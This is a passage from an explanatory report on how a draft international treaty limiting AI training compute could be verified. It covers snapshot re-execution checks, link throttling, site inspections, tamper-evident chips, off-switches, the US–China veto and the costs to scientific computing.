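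Even a perfect meter would not show an inspector what a cluster's operations were used for. A declared cluster of 1,000 H100s performs about 3.4 × 10^24 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation. The operator would have broken the treaty if it used them all to train one model, but not if it used them to answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. The classifiers described in the previous section could help inspectors tell these uses apart, though they make mistakes.

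Inspectors can check training more directly by using stored snapshots of the model. The developer saves the model's state at regular intervals and gives the inspector a hash of each snapshot, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Later, the inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from one snapshot to the next and compares the result with the stored snapshot. The inspector must allow for small differences because parallel chips do not always add numbers in the same order.

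Suppose a developer divides a run of 10^24 FLOP into 10,000 intervals and falsifies 5% of them. If the inspector reruns 60 intervals chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one false interval is 1 − 0.95^60, or 95%. The test takes 0.6% of the original computation, about 11 days on 16 H100s at 16-bit precision. If the developer falsified ten intervals, the chance of detection would fall to 6%. Storing the snapshots is also a burden, since for a model with 30 billion parameters each one takes up about 360 gigabytes and the full set 3.6 petabytes.

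Researchers have described several versions of this method but have not yet shown that any is both secure and efficient enough for a treaty. To repeat the training, inspectors would also need a computer that both sides trust. Snapshots cannot reveal a run the developer never declared, although usage records could help by showing computation that doesn't match any declared job.

### Slowing the links and visiting the sites

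Inspectors could instead try to make large runs impractical. One proposal, not yet built into any chip, would let a chip communicate quickly within a small approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte per second with chips outside it. In the trillion-parameter example, each chip does about 7 seconds of arithmetic per step and sends about 20 gigabytes. Sending that much data under the limit would take at least 20 seconds, so the chips would be idle around three-quarters of the time. But a developer that exchanged data only every 200 steps, as in the earlier example of training across several sites, would lose less than 2% of its time.

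Site visits need no new technology. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA already combines inspections with more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Data-centre inspectors could compare serial numbers with the register, check that cables match the declared network, and seal unused equipment. But frequent visits to thousands of small clusters would need a large staff, so the draft treaty would move such clusters into fewer buildings.

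Under the draft treaty, short-notice "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites also need approval from the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. The council takes its active decisions by consensus, so either country could block a visit to its own territory unless a separate rule applied to inspections.

### Secrets and the security of the controls

Companies have good reason to fear that inspectors would learn how they train their models. The draft treaty would bar inspectors from taking away data or storage devices, but they could still remember what they had read. Armed forces and intelligence services would be even less willing to admit foreign inspectors. At their sites, the draft allows more automated checks and less physical access. This may satisfy the host country, but other countries would have the least information about military and intelligence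 sites, which are the ones they fear most.

Protected circuits could eventually prove facts about a training run without revealing its code or data. On current Nvidia chips, however, they do not work across many GPUs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Intel's comparable technology for ordinary processors has had repeated security failures. A government with physical access to a chip and plenty of time might defeat protections that would stop a company.

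*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* therefore recommends controls that show signs of tampering rather than controls meant to prevent it. Nuclear seals work this way. A country can break one, but inspectors will notice. This standard is reasonable if inspectors visit often and governments respond to a broken seal, but it offers little protection in a country that has expelled inspectors.

Remote off-switches carry greater risks. In one scheme, a chip would slow to 1% of its normal speed if its licence was not renewed. Anyone who stole the keys used to sign the licences might be able to keep smuggled chips running or shut down legitimate data centres. China was reportedly already worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the H200, and a deliberate off-switch would give it a stronger reason to buy domestic chips.

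### Chips already in use

Security features built into new chips don't secure the millions already installed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. The total of five and a half to eight years is longer than the 3.9 years that leading chips have stayed in use for frontier training. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and think engineers could modify existing chips within one to two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, their plan relies on having people on site or switching the chips off.

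Critics of the draft treaty could also object that it leaves the hardware intact. A country with a site as large as Colossus 2 could in principle abandon the agreement and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two days, too quickly for diplomacy or sanctions to stop it. Destroying the chips would give other countries years of warning, but it would also end the useful services that run on them. Scher and colleagues think monitoring is good enough that the chips need not be destroyed. They mention mutual off-switches, or placing important clusters in third countries, as possible additions.

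### Who would control the limits

The draft treaty gives the United States and China a veto over the technical body's decisions. Other countries would have to accept limits set by the two powers with the most AI hardware, and those that refused would lose access to chips. Scher and colleagues defend the veto because it reflects who can build frontier AI today, and the council could admit more members. India or Brazil might still see it as a way to make the present order permanent, much as critics of the Non-Proliferation Treaty object to its separate rules for countries with nuclear weapons.

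Governments could also misuse the monitoring against their own citizens, for example by denying chips to political opponents. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because a handful of people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to people who think superintelligence is near and that its owners could control it. Requiring several governments to approve any decision to disable chips would be a safeguard whether or not that forecast is right. Researchers have proposed such shared control, but nobody has built a prototype.

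### The burden on ordinary science

The 16-chip limit would bring every supercomputer and many university clusters under international monitoring, whatever they are used for. The draft permits research on specific applications, such as climate models and drug discovery, and allows exceptions to the training cap for medical technology and other uses judged safe. Hobbyists would rarely notice the rules, but a biology department with 64 H100s would have to declare them and might have to move them to another building.

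Some of the technical controls would harm simulation more than AI training. In the grid example from the previous section, a chip needs 0.6 milliseconds to update its cells and then sends 13 megabytes to its neighbours. At 1 gigabyte per second, this transfer would take 13 milliseconds, over twenty times as long as the update. Unlike some training methods, a simulation cannot wait 200 steps before exchanging data.

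The draft would also let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of chips to separate AI from other work. Limiting a research centre to 64-bit arithmetic would make training much slower, but it would also prevent scientists from using the 8-bit units to emulate 64-bit calculations. On a B300, they would lose most of the chip's usefulness for matrix work.
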